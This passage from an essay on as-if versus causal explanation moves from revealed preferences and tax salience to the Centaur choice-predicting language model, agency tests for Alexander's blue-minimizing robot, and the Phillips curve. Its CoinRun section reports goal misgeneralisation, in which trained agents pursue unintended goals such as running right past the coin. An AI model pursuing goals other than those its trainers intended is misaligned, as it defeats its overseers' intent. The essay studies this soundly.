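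Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend a stricter position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). Economists were by then using brain scans and psychological experiments to criticise standard models. Gul and Pesendorfer reply that these models make no assumptions about the brain, so evidence about the brain can't refute them. They argue that economics and psychology address different questions, and that the evidence relevant to an economic model is what people choose and how their choices vary with their circumstances. Psychology may suggest new things to look for, but in their view economists don't need to add a mental process to a theory if it doesn't change any prediction about choices.

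This division of labour works well for many purposes. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, a reader defending economics points out that simple models predict that people will buy less of a good when its price rises, and that a legal maximum price will cause shortages. A housing official can use such a model to predict whether a rent cap will cause a shortage of flats without knowing why each tenant wants one.

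### Looking under the bonnet

The philosopher Daniel Hausman answered Friedman in *Why Look Under the Hood?* with a parody about buying a used car. In the parody, a good used car is one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, so the only test is whether it drives that way, and whatever a mechanic finds under the bonnet is irrelevant.

Hausman explains why this conclusion is wrong. A buyer who knew how the car would perform on every future journey would learn nothing useful from a mechanic. But she has only taken a test drive, and a worn brake cable is evidence of how the car will perform on a mountain road she hasn't driven yet. Similarly, a false assumption in an economic theory may be a sign that the theory will fail in circumstances where nobody has tested it. Hausman can therefore accept that the goal is successful prediction and still reject Friedman's conclusion that only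 a theory's past predictions are evidence that it will predict well.

*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes a theory that does try to explain how people reach their choices. In decision field theory, a person's attention shifts between the possible consequences of her options, and support for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold and she chooses it. A short time limit lowers the threshold, so she is more likely to stay with whatever option she favoured at the start. A fixed ranking of bundles doesn't take time limits into account. A follower of Gul and Pesendorfer could add the time allowed to the list of circumstances, but decision field theory gives a reason to add it and suggests what effect it might have.

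The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, against some critics, that revealed preferences can provide causal explanations, and good ones under the right conditions. Woodward's test of invariance gives her view some support. If a shop raises the price of oranges and sales fall as the estimated preferences predict, the relation between price and sales has held under an intervention on price, as Kepler's third law would if someone moved the Earth. We can then fairly say that the price rise caused the fall in sales, without explaining what went on in the customers' heads.

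We still need to ask which changes the relation holds after. An economist might reasonably expect it to hold after a change that leaves every product and price the same.

### A price tag that changed demand

Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested such a change in a supermarket in northern California, and published the results in 2009 as *Salience and Taxation*. American shops usually display prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. In this shop the tax on cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants was 7.375 per cent. For three weeks in early 2006 the researchers put an extra tag on about 750 of these products, showing the price with the tax included. A deodorant labelled $5 would have a second tag showing $5.37, the same amount customers paid at the till without the tag.

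Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8 per cent. To allow for other changes during those weeks, the researchers compared these sales with those of untagged products in the same shop and with sales in two nearby shops that had no extra tags. They also surveyed customers, most of whom knew which goods were taxed and roughly what the rate was. So the tags probably reminded shoppers of a tax they already knew about but weren't thinking about when they chose what to buy.

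A theory in which demand depends only on tastes, incomes and the prices people pay predicts no change. A defender can reconcile the theory with the result by redescribing the options. Deodorant with an extra tag could count as a different good from deodorant without one, and shoppers may rank the two however they like, so no choice contradicts the utility function.

If every change of circumstances makes a new bundle, no two trips can ever conflict, and Afriat's test can't detect inconsistency. The test works only because the same bundle can turn up on more than one trip. Hodgson makes a similar point about a diner who orders steak one day and fish the next. The steak may have been disappointing, or he may have since seen a report about mad cow disease, so we can always find a difference that makes him consistent. The new ranking is then close to the function made of 1s and 0s, and it doesn't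 predict how shoppers would respond to a 10 per cent tax or to smaller print on the tag.

Chetty and his colleagues had a better redescription. In their model, shoppers respond to a price p and a tax rate t as if the price were

p(1 + θt),

where θ is 1 for someone who takes full account of the tax and 0 for someone who ignores it. They estimated that θ was about 0.35 without the extra tags. On average, customers had been treating the $5 deodorant as if it cost 5 × (1 + 0.35 × 0.07375) = $5.13. The model is still a description of choices, and it applies to other tax rates, so it could be wrong.

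Gul and Pesendorfer could accept that formula. They discuss a comparable case, American tourists in Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road, and treat the habit as a limit on what the tourists are able to do, which avoids assuming that they want to be run over. But the researchers included θ because of a suspicion about causes, and that suspicion also gives reason to expect θ to change when the tax becomes easier or harder to see. θ did differ in their comparison of beer taxes across American states, where people hardly responded to taxes added at the till but did respond to taxes included in the shelf price.

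The cause also matters when deciding whether shops should have to display full prices. Sales could have fallen by 8 per cent because shoppers had been overlooking the tax, in which case the tags saved some of them from purchases they would have regretted. The same fall could have happened because shoppers disliked cluttered shelves, and then the tags made shopping worse for no benefit.

### Centaur, a language model that predicts choices

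Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced a much more powerful predictor of choices, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote the experiments out as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw, what they chose and what happened next. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, 0.15 per cent as many as Llama's own, which stayed fixed.

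They trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, and on experiments that differed from the training ones. Their score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made, averaged over all choices. The table converts the scores back into probabilities, where higher is better. Psychologists designed each of the rival models in the last column for a particular type of task.

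| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game with a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice between three slot machines, after no training on exactly three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 19% | 15% | no comparison |

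Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments for which the researchers had such a model. Its success with the new story and the third slot machine shows that it does more than look up old experiments.

Critics asked what Centaur was using to make these predictions. In every test, it saw a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in those earlier choices. With the task removed, Centaur still did better than the specialised models, but in other tests, with the earlier choices removed, it did worse.

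Choices are surprisingly easy to predict from earlier ones. Suppose a player picks the first of two slot machines 53 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the second machine for the next 47 turns. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But someone who played by that rule would never change machines. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) use a rule of this type to show why a good predictor may be a bad simulator. They then let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it.

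In one game, the first machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the odds swapped after 50 turns. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end. Llama without the extra training was worse at predicting choices but changed machines more convincingly. Both were compared with a simple simulated learner, not people. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people do after the sorting rule changed.

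The two teams also reported different results on the horizon task, a game in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play it alone, and reported that it earned about as much as people did, 54.12 points on average against 52.78, and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the effect of having more turns left. Both results can be right, because a player can match people's average score and overall amount of exploration without exploring more when more turns are left.

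Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, changed the instructions instead, using the four tasks on which Centaur fitted human behaviour best. In one version they deleted the instructions, and in another they replaced them with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text said. A model that followed this order would have predicted J throughout and fitted the human choices badly. Centaur fitted them less well than with the original instructions, but still better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When the prompt contained only the list of past choices, Centaur still beat those models on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

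That conclusion seems stronger than the test supports. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict never received the order to answer J, and the record of their earlier choices shows that they weren't following it. A sensible human forecaster would have disregarded it too. A better experiment would give the new instructions to real participants and check whether Centaur predicts how their choices change. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) also notes that the studies by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding each covered only four experiments, and that neither separated the effects of the text's content from those of its layout.

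Centaur's results on memory tests are harder to excuse. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a repost of a news report from *Science*. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. People make mistakes on longer lists because their short-term memory is limited. A language model can access the whole list, so no equivalent limit forces it to make those mistakes. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking, and that even if it did behave like a person, it is unclear what psychologists would learn from it.

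Binz and colleagues had partly answered this last objection in the original paper. They call Centaur a first step towards a theory of the mind and leave turning it into one to future work. They also give an example of how it could help. In an earlier study, people had chosen between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, generated the explanation that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. This rule fitted the choices much worse than Centaur did. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, and the new model fitted as well as Centaur and could be understood by a person.

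A predictor can be useful in this way even if nobody fully understands it. The improved model could still be an as-if explanation, because a good fit doesn't show that people compute a weighted average. Researchers could test the model further by changing how reliable the experts are and checking whether people's choices shift as it predicts.

Binz also told *Science* that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before recruiting people. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) took up this idea. AI agents built theories from experiments that each had 25 participants simulated by Centaur. The study then tested the theories on ten human experiments that had not been used to build them, and it reports that theories built from simulated choices can generalise to people. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also describes simulated participants as promising, but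 recommends that researchers keep checking any simulator against new human data. Those checks matter most when an experiment strains something like short-term memory, which limits people but not Centaur.

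## A robot that shoots blue things, and whether it has a goal

In his 2011 LessWrong post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a machine whose whole program the reader knows, unlike the process behind a shopper's choices, which nobody can look up. He asked whether an observer would be right to describe the machine's behaviour as pursuing a goal.

The robot has a camera and a laser on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and averages the red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops, fires the laser at the matching part of the world and carries on, and the program does nothing else.

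Anyone watching would say the robot minimises the amount of blue in the world. They might guess it is a surgical robot destroying cancer cells stained with blue dye, or a weapon against terrorists in blue uniforms. They can also use this summary to predict the robot's behaviour well. If a blue chair and a red chair are in its path, the robot will shoot the blue one.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires at the hologram, which a laser can't harm, and leaves the projector alone, however often it enters the room. A machine whose goal was to minimise blue would destroy the projector. Next he fits the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so yellow objects register as blue and the robot shoots them. It does nothing to stop people from fitting the lens or to correct for it afterwards.

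Alexander imagines adding a module with human-level intelligence that can see the robot's behaviour but not its program. Even if the module knew exactly how holograms work, the robot would still fire at them.

An observer could keep the summary by adding exceptions to it. They might say that the robot minimises whatever its present visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means drawing a curve so closely through the known points that it doesn't help predict the next one. With enough exceptions, the goal becomes an empty utility function that assigns a 1 to whatever the system does. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The people who commissioned it may have had a goal, but the program contains only a rule for firing.

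### Whether the program explains the goal away

One commenter on the post thought this argument proved too much. Saying that the robot has no goal because it only runs a program is like saying that it has no goal because it is only made of atoms. Physicists explained rainbows without showing that rainbows don't exist. Drawing on control theory, the commenter said that a system has a goal if it acts to keep some quantity at a set value. For the robot, the quantity is the number of blue objects, and the set value is zero. An object that lasers can't destroy is a disturbance too strong for the robot to overcome, as a severe enough cold spell would be for a thermostat.

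Alexander replied that a real goal should persist when the context changes. A robot with the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue-shooting robot would let the hacker reprogram it. The commenter answered that a system can have the goal of destroying blue objects without the further goal of being the best possible destroyer of them.

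The commenter seems right that finding the mechanism doesn't abolish the goal, and that a robot can have a goal without being able to resist hackers. A mouse looking for cheese has a goal if anything does, and it doesn't know how to resist a brain surgeon. But under the control-theory definition, the goal depends heavily on the robot's environment. The commenter says the robot is a control system because shooting blue objects in its environment destroys them. Another reader pointed out that blue aliens who thrived on laser energy would take the same machine for an automatic baby feeder. If the same program can have opposite goals depending on what lasers do to blue things, the goal doesn't explain why the robot fires.

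### The intentional stance

The best case for ascribing goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His intentional stance is a method of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

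Treating a system as if it has a goal can work better than studying its parts. Someone playing the strategy game *Civilization IV* against the computer could not calculate its next move by hand, even with all the code, but they can make predictions by treating it as trying to win. It will probably attack an undefended city on the border, and it will probably build a lot of pikemen against an army of mostly mounted units. These predictions cover positions that nobody has played before, and they would mostly still hold if the publisher rewrote the program in another language.

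Dennett argues that people who refuse to talk about goals miss something real. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body as he places an order. They would not see that the broker could have moved quite differently, telephoning the order instead of typing it, with the same effect on the market. In his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*, Dennett treats beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour. He considers them real because they allow a description much shorter than a list of every detail, which still predicts well even if it makes some mistakes.

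We can also use such a description to predict what would happen after a change. If the telephone line is dead, the broker will send an email. His goal is part of an explanation by Woodward's test, because the relation between goal and action still holds after the change.

The stance helps us predict people because they can do many things. Knowing that a woman wants to catch the nine o'clock train rules out most of what she might do this morning, and lets us predict that she will call a taxi if the bus doesn't come. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off. The rule "on below 19 degrees, off above" already covers everything it does, so adding that it wants the room at 19 degrees hardly narrows anything down.

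Saying that a thermostat has a goal can even mislead. If someone puts a candle next to the sensor, the heating stays off and the rest of the room gets cold. Someone who knew the thermostat's rule would predict this, but someone who thought it wanted a warm room would expect the heating to come on. Talking about the goal is still a handy way to say that the room will be at about 19 degrees whatever the weather.

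Dennett's supporters can therefore accept what Alexander says about the hologram. The robot is close to the thermostat end of the range, and the summary "it minimises blue" adds little to the firing rule. They would also say that the robot differs from a person only in degree, and that where to start talking about goals depends on how much doing so helps us predict behaviour.

### Changing what an action does

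*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a sharper test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The paper's example of a non-agent is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

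They work through a small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

because it can choose correctly and not slip, or choose wrongly and be saved by slipping. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9 this comes to 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

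| Situation | p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

In the original situation, a mouse that wants cheese behaves just like a mouse that always goes right out of habit. In the other two situations, the mouse that wants cheese switches to the left once it has had a chance to learn what changed.

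We can also test what the mouse wants for its own sake by handing out the cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects whether it gets any, but a mouse that likes being in the right-hand square will keep adjusting.

We can apply the test to Alexander's robot by replacing its laser with a sprayer that covers its target and everything nearby in blue paint. Each firing now creates more blue targets, but the program is the same, so the robot keeps firing. A machine that fired *because* firing reduced blue would stop once it had seen the results a few times. So the robot does not have the goal of reducing blue, even though assuming it did gave good predictions as long as the laser worked.

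On this test, to ascribe a goal is to make a causal claim. What the action does to the amount of blue must itself be a cause of the action, so that changing the effect changes the behaviour. The empty utility function can't fail in this way. (A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* had already suggested much the same test in 2011.)

A system can fail to adapt to a change and still have a goal, though. If someone secretly swaps a gardener's weedkiller for fertiliser, she may keep spraying for weeks, but she still wants to kill the weeds. So Kenton and colleagues count only changes that the system can find out about, as the mouse can over repeated trials.

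Wei Dai, commenting on Alexander's post, imagined a robot that behaves like the original but has something like a goal inside. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell it shoots will change colour, and picks the action that leaves the least blue in its prediction. With the sprayer fitted, it would also keep firing, because nothing it sees can alter that prediction, so the test would class it with the rock. But if an engineer edited the prediction so that shot cells stayed blue, Dai's robot would have no reason to fire, whereas the original robot contains no prediction to edit. When a system acts on a fixed false belief, we may need to intervene inside it to find out that it has a goal.

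Kenton and colleagues conclude from the test that a thermostat is not an agent by itself but is one together with the process that created it. If someone rebuilt the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have made a different thermostat if they had known about the change. Their conclusion fits Alexander's view that the goal belonged to the people who ordered the robot. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The training process counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally does not, because it is usually frozen afterwards and would need retraining to adapt.

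*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the formal version of the test for using special variables for mechanisms, such as the mouse's rule for choosing a side, without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. One can write essentially the same causal model with or without these variables, but the procedure finds an agent in only one version. The paper adds that the procedure is theoretical and that people can't apply it in practice. Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes. For example, if the model left out the cheese, the mouse's position would look like its goal.

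These problems are serious for a general method of finding agents. They matter less for a specific question, such as whether the robot will keep firing after someone swaps its laser for a sprayer, because anyone can test that.

### CoinRun: a trained agent with two possible goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran an experiment much like Alexander's on neural networks. They trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far right, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the right therefore earned the same reward.

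Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A crude program that just goes right, switching at random between running, jumping and ducking, got it in 55.50 per cent, because the coin is often in the way. The agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from being better at staying alive. The percentages didn't settle whether the agent was after the coin, so the researchers also watched it play. In one level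 it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

The coin may still have influenced the agent a little. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a different baseline, a policy that treats the coin as invisible, and the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy did.

In two of their other games, the training rewards fit more than one goal. In one, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem (89 per cent of 102 trials), so colour had mattered more than shape, though following either would have worked equally well in training. In the other, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as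 many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

Whether the CoinRun agent had the goal of going right depends on which of the two accounts of goals we use. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition is close to Dennett's. It compares how well a path is predicted by a model of a system heading for some goal and by a model of a system following a fixed table of responses to what is in front of it. They tested this on artificial paths through a grid. For a path that led reliably to where the target used to be, the goal model gave a probability about eight million times higher than the table did. For a path that started in an unfamiliar place and then wandered at random, the table did better. By this measure, a misgeneralising agent clearly has a goal, though not the intended one.

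By Kenton and colleagues' test, the agent probably doesn't have a goal. If someone reversed the controls, so that pressing right moved the player left, the frozen network would presumably keep pressing right. The two answers are compatible because they are about different changes. "It goes right" is a good guide to what the agent will do when the coin moves, but it would be a poor one after the controls change. We would then need to know whether the agent presses right because of where that takes it.

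### Finding out before the coin moves

Engineers would like to know which goal an agent has learned before they use it, and more varied training can help them choose that goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the results. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment, scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere. As with the faulty sound system in the shop, this works because the coin and the end of the level no longer always go together.

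The amount of variation needed is hard to guess. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, agents kept relying on its location until the researchers varied its position across quite a large region. Trainers also won't think to vary position unless they suspect it matters.

Stuart Armstrong has suggested leaving more of this work to the machine. In a later discussion of Alexander's robot, he supposes that it learned by reinforcement, with rewards for destroying blue objects. He suggests that a better-designed robot might notice that the blue things are mostly cancer cells, that some cancer cells aren't blue, and that its reward falls if it fires too hard. It could infer that the reward was a rough stand-in for destroying cancer. It would then act cautiously, in a way that suited all the plausible goals, and ask its programmers which one they meant. Armstrong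 stresses that this would not happen unless someone designed it in. One commenter doubted that asking would be easy, because such a system may learn abstract statistical patterns that are hard to show to a person. There is also no obvious rule for when it should stop and ask.

Armstrong and colleagues built a small version for CoinRun, using ACE, a proprietary algorithm from their company, Aligned AI. After the usual training, the agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, with no information about rewards there. ACE produced two goals that the original reward might have been for, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. One version of the agent pursued both. For the other, a person picked which of two pictures showed the intended goal, and the agent then trained further on that goal.

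| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program that goes right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

This is an improvement. In the level where the standard agent jumped against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. But the result comes from one game, and outsiders can't check how the proprietary algorithm produced the two candidates. The agent also had to see levels with moved coins first, so someone had already changed the relevant conditions.

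Researchers can also look inside the network. Langosco and colleagues' agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. Training used the critic's estimates to improve the actor. The researchers showed the critic images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

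An engineer who saw those estimates would have been right to conclude that the agent had not learned to value the coin. The estimates were highest when the player touched the end wall, so the engineer might also have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, the player would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going right.

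## The Phillips curve, which broke down when policy relied on it

People can change their behaviour when a government acts on a description of that behaviour, whereas the CoinRun agent's play was unaffected by what the researchers concluded about it. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a relation between unemployment and inflation that fitted British data for most of a century. In the 1960s many economists thought a government could use the curve to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the 1970s the United States and Britain had high inflation and high unemployment at the same time.

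### What Phillips found

Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, compared British unemployment with the growth of money wages from 1861 to 1957. He fitted a curve to the years before 1914:

y = 9.638/x^1.394 − 0.9,

where x is the percentage of workers unemployed and y is the percentage by which wages grew that year. The curve is steep when unemployment is low. It gives wage growth of 8.7 per cent at 1 per cent unemployment, 2.8 per cent at 2 per cent, and only 0.1 per cent at 5 per cent.

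Phillips then checked the curve against later years. From 1925 to 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages fell by 0.60 per cent a year, compared with the 0.56 per cent fall given by the curve. The curve matched the 1950s just as closely.

| Year | Actual wage growth | Growth according to the pre-1914 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1954 | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 1955 | 6.9% | 6.8% |
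| 1956 | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| 1957 | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The table makes the curve look slightly better than it should, because Phillips matched wages with unemployment from seven months earlier, a lag he added after seeing how the points lay. Still, few economic relations have fit so well forty years after the data they were based on.

Phillips also proposed a cause. When few people are out of work, employers bid against one another for staff and wages rise quickly. He thought the cost of living affected wages only when import prices rose very fast, as in 1951, when wages grew by 10.5 per cent and the curve gives 5.2. In other years, he argued, employers would have given the same pay rises even if they hadn't called them cost-of-living increases. His explanation did not account for the inflation that people expected.

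### From a finding to a choice

Phillips calculated that if productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, unemployment of a little under 2.5 per cent would keep prices stable. He called his conclusions tentative. Other economists turned his curve for wages into one for prices by assuming that firms add a fixed markup to their wage costs. According to Humphrey (1986), many then thought it offered a lasting choice among combinations of inflation and unemployment.

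The word "menu" comes from Samuelson and Solow's *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (1960). Their rough version of the curve for the United States paired stable prices with 5 to 6 per cent unemployment, and inflation of 4 to 5 per cent a year with 3 per cent unemployment.

The same paper explains well why data on a whole economy may not reveal the causes of inflation. Suppose firms raise prices only when costs rise, and wages respond quickly to the demand for labour. If the government spends more, wages will rise first and prices will follow. The extra spending caused both, but an observer would naturally blame the wage rises for the price rises. Hall and Hart (2012), in *The Samuelson-Solow Phillips curve and the great inflation*, note that Samuelson and Solow also pointed out that the curve could shift. They argue that Samuelson and Solow's paper still helped create the conditions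 for the inflation that followed. Historians disagree about how many people took it as advice to inflate.

Official annual averages for the United States show what happened next.

| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1965 | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 1969 | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| 1971 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 1975 | 8.5% | 9.1% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Up to 1969 the figures look like a Phillips curve, but in 1975 unemployment and inflation were both far higher than in 1965. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, and Phillips had made an exception for years when import prices soared, so 1975 is not a clean test of the curve. The 1971 figures are stronger evidence against it, because unemployment and inflation were both already well above their 1965 levels before the oil shock.

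### What Phelps and Friedman had predicted

Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had separately predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off would not last. *Phillips Curve*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Friedman's complaint that Phillips's analysis had a "basic defect", the failure to distinguish money wages from real wages, meaning what the money will buy. The entry gives the corrected relation as

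wage growth = expected inflation + f(U − Uₙ),

where U is unemployment and Uₙ is its "natural rate", the level at which wages rise just in line with expected inflation. (The formula leaves out the general upward trend in real wages.)

Hoover, in another encyclopedia entry, explains the causes they had in mind. When a government stimulates the economy, money wages and prices both rise. Workers notice their higher pay but don't realise at first that prices have risen faster than they expected, so they supply more labour and unemployment falls. Once they expect the higher inflation, they ask for wages that keep up with it, and unemployment returns to its natural rate while inflation stays at the higher rate.

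Phelps treated this as a problem of planning over time, because low unemployment today raises the inflation people expect and leaves the government with worse options later. Friedman reached this prediction by asking why workers accept the wages they do, even though he had argued that theories should be judged by their predictions and not by the realism of their assumptions.

### The Lucas critique in a small model

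Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), turned the point into a general criticism of how economists used statistical models. A very small model is enough to show the argument. Suppose that output exceeds its normal level by

y = 0.5(π − πᵉ) per cent,

where π is this year's inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. People expect the average inflation that policy delivers. For many years that average has been 2 per cent, with some accidental ups and downs, so πᵉ = 2 and

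y = 0.5π − 1.

An economist who plots output against inflation will find this line, with its slope of 0.5. At 6 per cent inflation it gives 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2, so a government that raises average inflation to 6 per cent can apparently have 2 points of extra output for good. But once people expect 6 per cent, the line becomes

y = 0.5π − 3,

and at 6 per cent inflation the gain is 0.5 × 6 − 3 = 0.

The slope is still 0.5, but the constant term, −0.5πᵉ, has gone from −1 to −3. The economist could not have predicted this from the old data, because expected inflation had never varied. Lucas points out that in his version of the model, adding past inflation to the equation would not have improved the fit.

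The gain can fade gradually. Suppose that each year people correct their inflation forecast by half of the previous year's error. If inflation stays at 6 per cent, they expect 2 per cent in the first year, then 4, 5 and 5.5, and the extra output shrinks from 2 points to 1, 0.5 and 0.25. To keep all 2 points, the government would have to hold inflation 4 points above what people expect, which means 6 per cent in the first year, then 8, 10 and 12.

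Lucas's own model also explains where the 0.5 comes from, and why it might change. A seller who sees the price of her goods rise can't tell whether her goods have become more valuable or whether all prices are going up. She should produce more only in the first case, so she responds to part of the rise. If τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected, the slope is

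β × τ²/(σ² + τ²),

where β is how strongly she would respond if she were sure. With β = 1 and equal variances, the slope is 0.5. If erratic policy triples σ², the slope falls to 0.25, because most of the price rises she sees are now general inflation.

Lucas accepted that the big statistical models made good short-term forecasts, but he said that the features behind this success had nothing to do with judging policies, and that simulations of alternative policies "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the real consequences. Forecasters often corrected their equations by shifting the constant whenever recent errors all went the same way. In the small model, someone who did this would soon move the constant from −1 to −3 and forecast accurately again, but the government would have raised inflation by then.

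Lucas applied the same argument to a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms expected any change in the credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was usually off for five years and then on for one, turning it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. He thought the true figure was probably somewhat smaller, because his calculation assumed that firms could adjust fully within a year.

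### When using a description changes its causes

A government that raised inflation because the Phillips curve had predicted well would change the expectations that the curve depended on. It is as if the owner of the gearbox flipped the switch because the statistical model had been so accurate. Kepler's rules don't have this problem, because a planet's orbit doesn't depend on what astronomers do with them. Workers would change their expectations once they noticed what was happening to prices, even if they had never heard of Phillips.

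Using a relation doesn't always destroy it, though. In 1925–29 the British government was holding down demand to restore the pound's pre-war value in gold, and the curve still fit Phillips's figures for those years. This was probably because the cost of living changed little, so people had no reason to expect lasting inflation. The relation held under that change in policy but not under a lasting rise in average inflation.

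*Gears vs Behavior* uses the episode as its main example of a statistical model that "completely fell apart" because it had no gears. That is a little unfair to Phillips, who did describe a mechanism in which employers bid for workers. His mechanism was incomplete, and the missing part didn't matter until policy changed it.

We also can't work out from the critique how fast a relation will shift. In October 1979 the American central bank, under Paul Volcker, changed its policy to bring inflation down. If people had adjusted their expectations as soon as the policy changed, inflation could have fallen without much unemployment. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that the new policy directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, when unemployment averaged 9.7 per cent. He did find substantial evidence that the relation between short-term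 and long-term interest rates had changed. Perhaps bond traders revised their expectations sooner than the people who negotiated wages.

### Models built from individual decisions

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from the decisions of individual households and firms. They hoped that people's tastes and the available technology would stay the same when policy changed, so that they could use these to work out how households and firms would behave under the new policy.

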